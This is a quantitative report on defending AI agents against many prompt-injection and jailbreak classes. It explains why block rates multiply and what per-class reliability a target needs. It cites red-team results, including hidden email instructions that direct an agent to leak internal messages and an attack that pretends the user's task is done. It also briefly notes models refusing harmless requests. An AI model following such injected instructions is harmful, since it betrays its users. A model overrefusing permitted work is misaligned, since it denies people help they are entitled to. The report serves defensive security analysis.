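# Defending against many attack classes: how block rates multiply and what reliability each class needs

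## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Anyone who defends a computer system faces many kinds of attack, and an attacker often needs only one of them to work. If success against one kind of attack is unrelated to success against the others, the chance of stopping every kind is the product of the chances of stopping each. Suppose a defence stops each of ten kinds of attack 95% of the time. Its chance of stopping all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

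0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An attacker who tries all ten therefore gets through in about 40% of cases, although no single kind of attack works more than 5% of the time.

The arithmetic holds for burglar alarms and computer networks. It is also well suited to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their defences stop most attacks but seldom all of them.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

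An attack here is an input designed to make an AI system do something its developer or user does not want. Most of the testing covers two kinds of attack.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the person typing to the model, so the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks" meant to get around restrictions on what the model may produce.

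A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an AI agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given it. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an email, and hidden text in the email tells the agent to send recent internal messages to an outsider. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim, and one planted web page can compromise any agent that reads it. NIST attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It calls this form "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to override the developer's instructions. In this report, "prompt injection" means the indirect form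 unless otherwise specified.

### Classes, attempts and rates

An attack class is a group of attacks that use the same technique or enter by the same route. Instructions hidden in emails might make up one class and instructions hidden in web pages another. An attempt is a single use of an attack against the system. A scenario is a test situation defined by a task, its setting and the attacker's goal. Testers often make many attempts in the same scenario.

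The block rate is the probability that the defence stops a class of attack, and the attack success rate is one minus the block rate. Both need a stated unit, such as per attempt or per scenario, because the rates can differ greatly between units. In one test reported in Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The block rate was therefore 99.44% per attempt and 67.5% per scenario over 200 attempts.

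If a system faces ten independent classes, each with the block rate from that test, multiplying the per-attempt rates gives an overall block rate of about 95%, while multiplying the per-scenario rates gives about 2%. Both are correct, because the first applies to an attacker who gets one attempt in each class and the second to an attacker who gets 200 attempts in each.

Independence means that knowing whether the defence stopped one class gives no information about whether it stopped the others. In the ten-class example, the defence would stop the second class 95% of the time whether or not it had stopped the first.

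### Lusser's law

Engineers knew this multiplication rule long before there were attacks on chatbots. They call it Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. It applies to components "in series", meaning that the whole system works only if every component works. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities.

The law came out of work on the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany used in the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1s all failed although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts, and Lusser derived the law when they called him in to find out why. A textbook footnote that Technocrazed reposted, citing the reliability author Bazovsky, adds that the designers first assumed the missile would be as reliable as its weakest part. When that proved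 too optimistic, they used the average reliability of all the parts, which was even worse.

Accounts of Lusser's role differ. Høyland and Rausand describe him as a mathematician and a consultant, while The American Spectator's *Lusser’s Law*, a column by the reporter Reid Collins, credits him with engineering the V-1 itself. According to the footnote, a mathematician named Erich Pieruschka helped formulate the law, so Høyland and Rausand may have treated two people as one.

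The three rules give very different answers when applied to attacks. Take nine classes with a block rate of 99% and a tenth with 90%:

| Rule | Overall defence success |
|---|---|
| Average of the classes | 98.1% |
| Weakest class | 90% |
| Product of the classes | 82.2% |

The product is lower than the weakest class's block rate because the other nine classes also fail sometimes, including on some occasions when the weakest class holds. The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link is correct as an upper limit, since a series system can never be more reliable than its worst component. But it overestimates the system's reliability and is a poor guide to where to spend effort. As *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) recalls, reliability engineers once saw little sense in making some links of a chain much stronger than the others. In the example above, however, raising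 the nine strong classes from 99% to 99.9% lifts overall success from 82% to 89% without any change to the weakest class.

The effect is severe when a system has many parts. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work only 60% of the time, and that one with 300 such components would work 5% of the time. Each part must therefore be much more reliable than the whole needs to be. The multiplication is sound, but its result depends on the rates that go into it, and engineers can improve components or install backups. Lusser told Collins in the mid-1950s that people could never go to the moon because too much could go wrong, but astronauts landed there in 1969.

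Carhart also set aside failures caused by enemy action, classing them separately as "vulnerability". This distinction matters for security because a missile's flight tests all its critical components, whereas an attacker chooses which parts of a defence to test. Applying the law to security therefore requires an extra assumption about the attacker.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to attack classes, the argument runs as follows.

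1. There is a definite and complete list of attack classes, numbered 1 to n.
2. The defence has a fixed block rate against each class: b₁ for the first, b₂ for the second, and so on.
3. Outcomes are independent across classes.
4. The attacker can try every class and needs only one success.

Overall defence success, the probability that no class gets through, is then

b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

or bⁿ if every class has the same block rate b.

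The block rates multiply because each one applies equally to attackers who have already failed with other classes. If 1,000 attackers each try the ten classes in turn against a defence that blocks 95% of attacks in every class, about 950 fail with the first class. By premise 3, those 950 are as likely as anyone else to fail with the second, so about 95% of them, or 903, fail again. After ten classes, about 599 have failed every time and the other 401 have got in.

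*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a paper on computer security from the research organisation RAND, reaches the same form by counting attackers instead of classes. The defender succeeds only if every attacker fails. If each of N attackers has probability p of beating a single defence, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. Lohn initially assumes equal probabilities and independence, calls both simplifications, and later relaxes the independence assumption. Lohn says the model is meant to build intuition, not to give exact specifications for a defence. It seems right to use the version with classes the same way, since each of its premises is open to doubt.

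The doubts do not all shift the result in the same direction. If the list in premise 1 omits a class, the product lacks a factor, and because no factor can be larger than 1, the result is too high or at best unchanged. NIST arranges attacks on generative AI into named classes, but it lists some of them several times because one technique can serve different goals. Counting the entries would therefore give a different n from counting the techniques.

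Premise 2 is most likely to be false when testers measure the block rate on old attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, in which case the measured rate is too high.

When premises 3 and 4 are false, the defender tends to do better than the product rule predicts. On premise 3, parts that fail for a common reason tend to fail together. PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page from an engineering software company, works through the extreme case, in which two components of reliability R always fail together. In series, the pair has reliability R, higher than the R² that the product rule predicts. On premise 4, an attacker with the time or skill to try only three of the ten classes faces an overall block rate of 0.95³, or 86%, rather than the 60% for all ten.

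### Two readings of a block rate

Even with all four premises granted, "the block rate is 95%" can mean two different things.

A block rate can be a frequency. Carhart explains the reliability of a rocket motor this way, as the share of many measured motors whose thrust stays within the required limits for the required time. In this sense, a 95% block rate means that the defence stops about 95 of every 100 attempts or scenarios.

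A block rate can also be a degree of belief about one particular system. Spacecraft builders needed this second reading because they make only a few of each design. In the foreword to a series of reports on practical reliability, NASA observes that a percentage of successful items means much less for such systems than for products with large samples, and that reliability depends more on engineering confidence that the item will work. In this sense, a block rate expresses how sure someone is that no attack of a given class will work on this system.

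Two suppliers might each give a company a figure of 95% for defending its email agent against one class of attack. The first sells a filter that catches 95 of every 100 malicious emails in that class and misses the rest at random. The second has redesigned the agent so that these attacks should never work, and is 95% confident in the redesign. In this example, any flaw in the redesign would let every such email through.

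| | Filter that misses 5 in 100 | Redesign that is 95% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first malicious email gets through | 5% | 5% |
| Average number that get through out of 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance that the second gets through if the first did not | 5% | 0% |

The two offers are equally good against a single email, and they allow the same number of breaches on average. But a company that cannot tolerate even one breach should much prefer the redesign, because a patient attacker will almost certainly beat the filter and has only a 5% chance of ever beating the redesign. One realistic trial also settles whether the redesign works, but reveals almost nothing about the filter.

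The opening example can be read in the same two ways. If the ten rates of 95% are frequencies per attempt, their product of 60% is the share of rounds the defence survives, where a round is one attempt in each class. An attacker who can make five rounds of attempts gets in with probability 92%. If the ten rates are degrees of belief, 60% is the probability that the system has no open class, and an attacker who fails in the first round will also fail in the next four. Under this second reading, independence also has a different meaning, which is that finding one class open should not change anyone's confidence about the other nine. That is hard to maintain if the same team checked all ten with the same tools.

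Real systems can fall between the two. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. Against Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in the same scenario, so the average doesn't describe any of the 14. In the other 13, every attempt failed, which is what we would expect if they were closed, though 200 failures can't prove that. The scenario with the successes was open, but only about one attempt in 13 worked there, so an attacker would usually have needed several tries to find that out.

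## The product rule and the per-class rate a target requires

The product rule is a special case of a rule that holds whether or not the attack classes are independent. The probability that a defence stops two classes is the probability that it stops the first, multiplied by the probability that it stops the second given that it stopped the first. Each further class multiplies the result by the probability that the defence stops that class given that it stopped all the earlier ones. If the classes are independent, each factor is the block rate of its class.

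Write P for overall defence success. If every class has the same block rate b, then P = bⁿ, which gives these values:

| Block rate per class | 5 classes | 10 classes | 20 classes | 50 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

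A defence that blocks 90% of attempts in each of 50 classes stops a full round, with one attempt per class, about one time in 200. At 99%, it does so about six times in ten. The attack success rates, 10% and 1%, show this difference more clearly than the block rates do, and adding them up across the classes gives a quick estimate of the result. Ten classes at 10%, twenty at 5% and a hundred at 1% all add up to 100%, and in all three cases the defence blocks every attempt in 34% to 37% of rounds. Ten classes at 1% and a hundred at 0.1% both add up to 10%, and in both cases the defence blocks every attempt in about 90% of rounds.

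### What "compounds" means

Each added attack class reduces overall success by the same fraction of what is left, so the chance of a breach grows more and more slowly as classes are added. With a block rate of 99% per class, the first class lowers overall success by one percentage point, from 100% to 99%, and the hundredth lowers it by only 0.37 points. The common phrase "risk compounds across attack classes" can therefore mislead, because it suggests the accelerating growth of compound interest.

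Write u for the attack success rate, so that u = 1 − b. The chance of at least one breach across n equal classes is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ = nu − n(n − 1)u²/2 + …

While nu is small, the first term dominates and the chance of a breach grows almost in proportion to the number of classes. The later terms then start to matter, as they do here for an attack success rate of 1%:

| Classes | Sum of attack success rates (nu) | Chance of a breach |
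|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 300% | 95.1% |

The sum of the attack success rates can exceed 100% because it is the average number of classes that get through per round, not a probability. With ten independent classes that each have a 5% attack success rate, a thousand rounds produce about 500 successful attacks, but these fall in only about 401 rounds because some rounds contain two or more. Such a round counts once toward the chance of a breach but several times toward the sum, so the chance of a breach can never exceed the sum. This limit also holds when the classes are linked.

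Overall success decays exponentially as the number of attack classes grows. It halves with every 69 extra classes at a per-class block rate of 99%, every 13 or 14 at 95%, and every 6 or 7 at 90%.

### The rate a target requires

A defender usually starts from the other end, with a target T for overall success, and wants to know how good the defence must be against each class. Setting bⁿ equal to T and taking the nth root gives

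b = T^(1/n)

| Classes | Block rate needed for 90% overall | Block rate needed for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.91% | 99.80% |
| 10 | 98.95% | 99.90% |
| 20 | 99.47% | 99.95% |
| 50 | 99.79% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 99.89% | 99.99% |

A defender can approximate the attack success rate allowed for each class without taking roots by dividing the total accepted chance of a breach, 1 − T, by the number of classes. For a 90% target and ten classes, this gives 10%/10, or 1%, whereas the exact formula gives 1.05%. The approximation is always slightly stricter than necessary because the chance of a breach is never more than the sum of the per-class rates. The gap is wider for lower targets. For a 50% target and ten classes, the approximation allows 5% per class and the exact formula allows 6.7%.

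The same equation also gives the largest number of classes that a block rate can support. The condition bⁿ ≥ T becomes n ln b ≥ ln T after taking logarithms. Since ln b is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≤ ln T / ln b

| Block rate per class | Most classes for 90% overall | Most classes for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 10 |
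| 99.99% | 1,053 | 100 |

Cutting the attack success rate to a tenth lets a defence handle roughly ten times as many classes, so improvements that look tiny in percentage terms are very valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, reports a block rate of 99.79% per query against indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a system faced many independent classes and blocked each at the same rate, the old rate would meet a 90% target for two classes and the new one for about 50. The new rate would meet a 99% target for only four.

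### The same calculation in statistics

Statisticians deal with the same problem when they run many tests at once. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false finding, so ten such independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one. An attacker who tries ten classes against a 95% block rate has the same 40% chance of at least one breach, because the calculation is identical. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false finding the family-wise error rate, and it corresponds to one minus overall defence success.

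The two ways of setting a per-class rate match two standard corrections for multiple testing. The Šidák correction, from a 1967 paper by Zbyněk Šidák, sets the level of each of m tests at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), where α is the accepted family-wise error rate. This is the root formula written in terms of failures. The Bonferroni correction uses the shortcut, α/m. For ten tests and a family-wise rate of 5%, the Šidák level is 0.512% per test and the Bonferroni level is 0.5%.

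Šidák's and Bonferroni's levels are nearly equal, but they rest on different assumptions. Šidák's level is exact for independent tests and stricter than necessary when false findings tend to occur together. It is too lenient when a false finding in one test makes false findings in the others less likely. Bonferroni's level keeps the family-wise rate within α in all of these cases. A defender who isn't sure that the classes are independent can therefore divide the accepted chance of a breach equally among them. This keeps the overall chance within the accepted limit whether or not the classes are independent, and it requires only slightly higher block rates.

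Unlike a statistician, who knows how many tests there are and can set the significance level of each by choosing a threshold, a defender has to find out what the attack classes are. The defender can also reach a required block rate only by improving the defence and measuring the result.

### Unequal block rates

Real block rates differ between classes, often by a lot. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks, which come from the user, and 3.77% for indirect ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives block rates of 99.99% and 99.79% for the same two classes, or attack success rates of 0.01% and 0.21%.

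If the two routes are independent and an attacker makes one attempt by each, the chance of a breach is about 3.8% for the older model and 0.22% for the newer one. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the indirect route. If OpenAI had made the older model block every direct attack but left the indirect route unchanged, the chance of a breach would still have been 3.77%.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests measured how often each new model refused to give unsafe help on five subjects. Each subject had a fixed set of hostile prompts that attacker models had written to get past OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models in the same family as Astra. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the five refusal rates using the three rules for combining rates.

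| Subject of the prompts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Average | 96.0% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Weakest | 91.5% | 79.8% | 73.0% |
| Product | 81.4% | 45.1% | 32.4% |

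The products are only illustrative. The five sets differ by subject rather than by technique or route, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack gains nothing from a prompt about violence. If outcomes are independent, each product is the chance that a model refuses all five prompts when one is drawn at random from each set. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses when its models are deployed. Its error margins on the five rates make Astra's 81.4% uncertain by about four points either way.

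Even so, a modest difference in averages can mean a large difference in products. Astra's average is about 11 points above Sol's, but its product is 36 points higher. For a given average, the product is highest when all the rates are equal, so uneven rates lower it. The effect is small for Astra, because five classes at its average of 96.0% would give 81.5%, only slightly above its actual product.

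The weakest class caps the overall rate and raises the rates the other classes need. With cybersecurity at 91.5%, the overall rate cannot reach 95% even if the other four classes are perfect. It can reach 90%, but the other four would need a joint success rate of 0.90/0.915, or 98.4%, which means 99.6% each. If all five rates were equal, 97.9% each would be enough.

If only bᵢ changes, the rest of the product stays constant at P/bᵢ, so a gain in bᵢ raises overall success by P/bᵢ times that gain. This multiplier is largest for the class with the smallest bᵢ. For Astra, raising the cybersecurity block rate by one percentage point raises overall success by 0.89 points, while the same gain in severe violence raises it by 0.83 points.

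That advantage for the weakest class is surprisingly small because, when all the block rates are high, raising any one of them by a percentage point raises the product by nearly the same amount. The stronger reason to work on the weakest class is that it has more failures to remove. Halving the attack success rate in cybersecurity, from 8.5% to 4.25%, would raise Astra's product by 3.8 points, while halving it in severe violence, from 1.7% to 0.85%, would raise it by 0.7 points. If both take the same effort, halving the cybersecurity rate gains about five times as much, but if it takes ten times the effort, halving the severe violence rate gains more per unit of effort.

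### Sharing out a failure budget

The accepted chance of a breach, 1 − T, is the failure budget, which the defender must divide among the classes. Aviation offers an example of an equal split. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a safety objective for aircraft systems of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may cause at most one accident per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

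This is Bonferroni's division, and Šidák's exact formula would give practically the same answer with numbers this small. But the answer depends on the assumed count. If an aircraft had 200 such conditions, each at its limit, the total would be twice the objective.

An equal split is easy to explain and to check. It is wasteful, though, if some classes are much cheaper to defend against than others. Suppose that cutting the attack success rate of class i to uᵢ costs

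cᵢ ln(1/uᵢ)

where cᵢ is higher for classes that are harder to defend against. Under this formula, every halving of the rate in a given class costs the same amount, whether it goes from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The defender wants the lowest total cost at which the rates still add up to the budget, B.

At a rate of uᵢ, the price of removing a little more attack success is cᵢ/uᵢ per unit. Suppose this price is higher for one class than for another. The defender can then let the rate rise slightly in the expensive class, lower it by the same amount in the cheap one, and save money without changing the sum. Such savings run out only when the price is the same in every class. At the cheapest split, then, uᵢ is proportional to cᵢ, and since the rates must add up to B,

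uᵢ = B × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

For example, an email agent might face instructions hidden in emails, web pages and attached documents. Each class of attack currently gets through 20% of the time, so the agent blocks all three 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The company wants to raise this to 90%, which leaves a failure budget of 10%.

| Class | Cost of each halving | Cheapest attack success rate | Halvings needed from 20% |
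|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | $10,000 | 1% | 4.32 |
| Web pages | $30,000 | 3% | 2.74 |
| Documents | $60,000 | 6% | 1.74 |

The total cost is about $230,000. An equal split, with each class at 3.33%, would need 2.58 halvings in every class and cost about $258,000. The cheapest plan leaves documents six times as likely to get through as emails, but that does not mean it neglects the weakest class.

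The rule also gives an order for spending the money. The company should start with emails alone, since they offer the largest reduction per dollar, until their rate falls to 6.7%. At that point web pages offer equally good value, so the company should reduce both rates together until emails are at 3.3% and web pages at 10%. It should then reduce all three rates in proportion until they reach 1%, 3% and 6%.

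With those rates, the overall block rate is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.94, or 90.3%, slightly better than the target because the budget adds the attack success rates instead of multiplying the block rates. If the budget uses the exact product, the odds of an attack succeeding, uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ), should be proportional to cost. The attack success rates then become 1.07%, 3.14% and 6.08%, a difference too small to matter because the costs can only be estimated roughly.

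The form of the cost formula matters more. If each halving cost twice as much as the one before, so that the cost for class i was cᵢ/uᵢ, the rates that minimize the combined cost would be proportional to the square root of cᵢ. With coefficients in the same ratio of 1 to 3 to 6, they would be 1.9%, 3.3% and 4.7%. Classes with lower coefficients still get stricter targets, but the split is closer to equal.

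Neither formula allows for a redesign that closes a class completely at a fixed price. In the example, the company could stop the agent from opening attached documents. That would save the roughly $104,000 it was going to spend on that class and release 6% of the budget to the other two. Emails could then stay at 2.5% and web pages at 7.5%, and the cost of the whole defence would fall from about $230,000 to $72,000. Closing the class is therefore worthwhile if it costs no more than about $157,000, including the value of whatever the agent can no longer do.

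The budget so far treats all breaches as equally bad. If a breach through class i does damage hᵢ, the defender can limit expected damage instead, and the breach rates that minimize the cost of defense are proportional to cᵢ/hᵢ. A class that is expensive to defend against may still need a strict target if its breaches do enough harm.

Raising the block rate can also block more legitimate requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI also notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Wrongful blocks accumulate across filters. If a defender uses a separate filter for each of ten attack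 classes, and each independently blocks 1% of legitimate requests, together they block 9.6% of legitimate requests.

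## What counts as a separate attack class

The product rule requires a number of classes, n, but a defender can't count attack classes as an engineer counts missile parts. Someone has to decide which attacks to group together, and that decision changes the calculated result even when the system stays the same.

The way a tester divides attacks into classes can change the overall success rate even when the agent, its defences and the attacks stay the same. A defence that blocks 95% of attacks in each of ten classes has an overall success rate of 59.9%. If one class is instructions hidden in emails, a tester could split it into instructions in the subject line and instructions in the body. Using the old 95% rate for both halves means multiplying eleven rates instead of ten, which lowers the result to 56.9%. Splitting all ten classes this way gives 35.8%, and splitting them all again gives 12.9%.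 Merging the original ten into a single class with a 95% rate gives 95%.

The error lies in copying the rate. The block rate of the parent class must equal the joint rate of its parts, which is the probability that the defence stops both:

b(parent) = b(first part) × b(second part, given that the defence stopped the first)

If the two halves of the email class are independent and equally well defended, each must have a block rate of √0.95, or about 97.5%, for the whole class to have 95%. If the halves always succeed or fail together, each has a block rate of 95%, but the second half multiplies the product by 100%, because a defence that stops the first half is certain to stop the second. Emails therefore contribute 95% to the product however finely the tester divides them.

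Measurement might still show that the two halves are independent and that each has a block rate of 95% per attempt. In that case 56.9% is correct, but it applies to a longer round, in which the attacker makes one attempt with each half instead of one attempt with emails as a whole. The block rate for the whole email class over those two attempts is 0.95², or 90.25%, and using that figure in the ten-class product also gives 56.9%.

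The same care applies when dividing a failure budget. With a budget of 10% and ten classes, emails may get through 1% of the time, so if the email class is split in two, each half should receive 0.5%. Dividing the whole budget by eleven instead gives each half 0.91%, which nearly doubles the allowance for emails and tightens the limit on the other nine classes for no reason.

### What published lists count

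Security organisations publish many lists of attacks, and their lengths vary enormously. RAND (2024) names 38 ways to steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and sorts them into nine categories. A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to steal research know-how, in the same nine categories. It marks six entries as new, but the lists differ by more than those six. The entries for undermining access control fall from four to two, while those for "nontrivial access to data or networks" rise from three to nine, only two of which are marked as new. Some of this reflects the different target, and some seems to be regrouping.

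MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what computer intruders do. It is divided into tactics (what the intruder is trying to achieve), techniques and sub-techniques. For company networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 14, 216 and 475 a year earlier in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). These counts can change without any computer becoming easier or harder to break into. In April, MITRE added the fifteenth tactic by splitting "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". In the same release, it combined two techniques in the catalogue for industrial control systems, "Default Credentials" and "Hardcoded Credentials", as sub-techniques of a single technique.

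MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' glossary page *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May 2026 release at about 101 techniques, but that number will soon change. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. By contrast, the Top 10 for applications built on language models, from the software security foundation OWASP (2026), always has ten entries.

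The last column of this table applies the product rule to each count, with a block rate of 99% for every entry.

| List | Entries | Product at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model applications | 10 risks | 90.4% |
| RAND, model weights | 9 categories | 91.4% |
| RAND, model weights | 38 vectors | 68.3% |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, research know-how | 44 vectors | 64.3% |
| MITRE ATLAS | about 101 techniques | 36% |
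| MITRE ATT&CK, company networks | 227 techniques | 10.2% |
| MITRE ATT&CK, company networks | 479 sub-techniques | 0.8% |

These products are not estimates of anyone's security, because the counts are arbitrary and many of the entries would not be enough for a breach on their own. An intruder usually needs several ATT&CK techniques in succession, so stopping one may stop the whole intrusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that a real campaign would typically chain together the techniques they list, although they also hold that distinct vectors can independently lead to a compromise.

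OWASP's list mixes attacks with design weaknesses and consequences. Among the ten risks given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design weakness (an agent has more power than it needs), and sensitive information disclosure is a consequence. One hidden instruction could involve all three, so multiplying block rates across the list would count it three times.

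### Where to draw the lines

The product rule works best if every attack belongs to exactly one class, each class can cause a breach by itself, and success against one class is unrelated to success against the others. Attacks can be grouped into classes in at least four ways: by technique, by entry point, by the vulnerability exploited, and by the defence needed.

Testers usually sort attacks by technique, but this gives no definite count because the number of classes depends heavily on the method of counting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers had a language model label the submissions by strategy, which produced more than 150,000 labels. Grouping similar labels by computer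 left nearly 1,000 clusters. Another model condensed these to a short list, which the researchers edited by hand into 27 strategies. If each class has a 99% block rate, the rates multiply to 76% for 27 classes and 0.004% for 1,000. The 27 strategies also overlap, since the average attempt used about four of them.

Entry points are much easier to count. A defender can use an agent's design to list every channel it reads, such as emails, web pages and documents, and each malicious instruction normally arrives through one of them. But the same trick may work through many channels. In the competition, one participant wrote 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If this template works against a model in an email, it is probably more likely to work on a web page too, so the two channels are not independent.

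Sorting by vulnerability deals with that directly, because it puts attacks that exploit the same flaw in the same class. This is often practical in ordinary software, where a vulnerability tends to be a particular coding mistake that a patch removes. Nobody can yet locate most of the corresponding flaws inside a language model, so testers have to infer them from the attacks that work.

The remaining option is to classify attacks by the defenses needed to stop them. One part of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five-part test for a separate entry is that it must require different security measures from other entries. If a fix for one attack would also stop another, the two belong together.

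Grouping attacks by the fix they share seems the best practical fit for the product rule. Attacks that share a fix are likely to succeed or fail together, so putting them in one class removes much of the dependence between classes, and a failure budget is divided among fixes anyway. However, the classes change with the available defences, and one new defence can merge several of them. A list of entry points is still useful for checking that no channel has been left out.

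### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Developers who count attacks instead of the fixes they call for can also misjudge how much a defence has learned. Developers often use one AI system to find attacks that work against another, then retrain the target to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training. One method used prewritten text, and the other two revised their attacks for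 up to about 250 attempts per task.

The most successful of the three methods hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks. For the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection, the highest rate among the three methods was 27.5%. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded examples of good behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked out of 40. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attack tool.

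| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, but it led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. He et al. attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both tools have features to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of rewordings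 may therefore learn to resist only a few techniques.

To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks of a kind the tools had not produced. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward for a successful attack that its known strategies do not explain, reached about 0.6.

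PIPETTE-Red's collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it led to the strongest defence in every comparison. So a large collection does no harm in itself, but if the explanation is right, it doesn't guarantee variety.

The evidence for that explanation is suggestive but thin. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are one or two tasks. The fourth is eight tasks, but even that could be luck. By a rough calculation that treats the two copies' results as unrelated, equally good defences would differ by that much about one time in ten. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates are far higher than a random selection would give. They have not checked the grading model against human judgement, and they do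 not claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

The study gives a good reason not to use the number of successful attacks as n. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises customers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered. That is a better measure, but it still depends on how the vendor counts. For example, He and colleagues set their number of strategies at 32 after considering 16 and 64.

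### Classes missing from the list

A list of attack classes can also be incomplete. RAND says in both reports that its lists are not exhaustive, and it assumes that some attack vectors are unknown to security experts, partly because the most capable intruders often go undetected for years.

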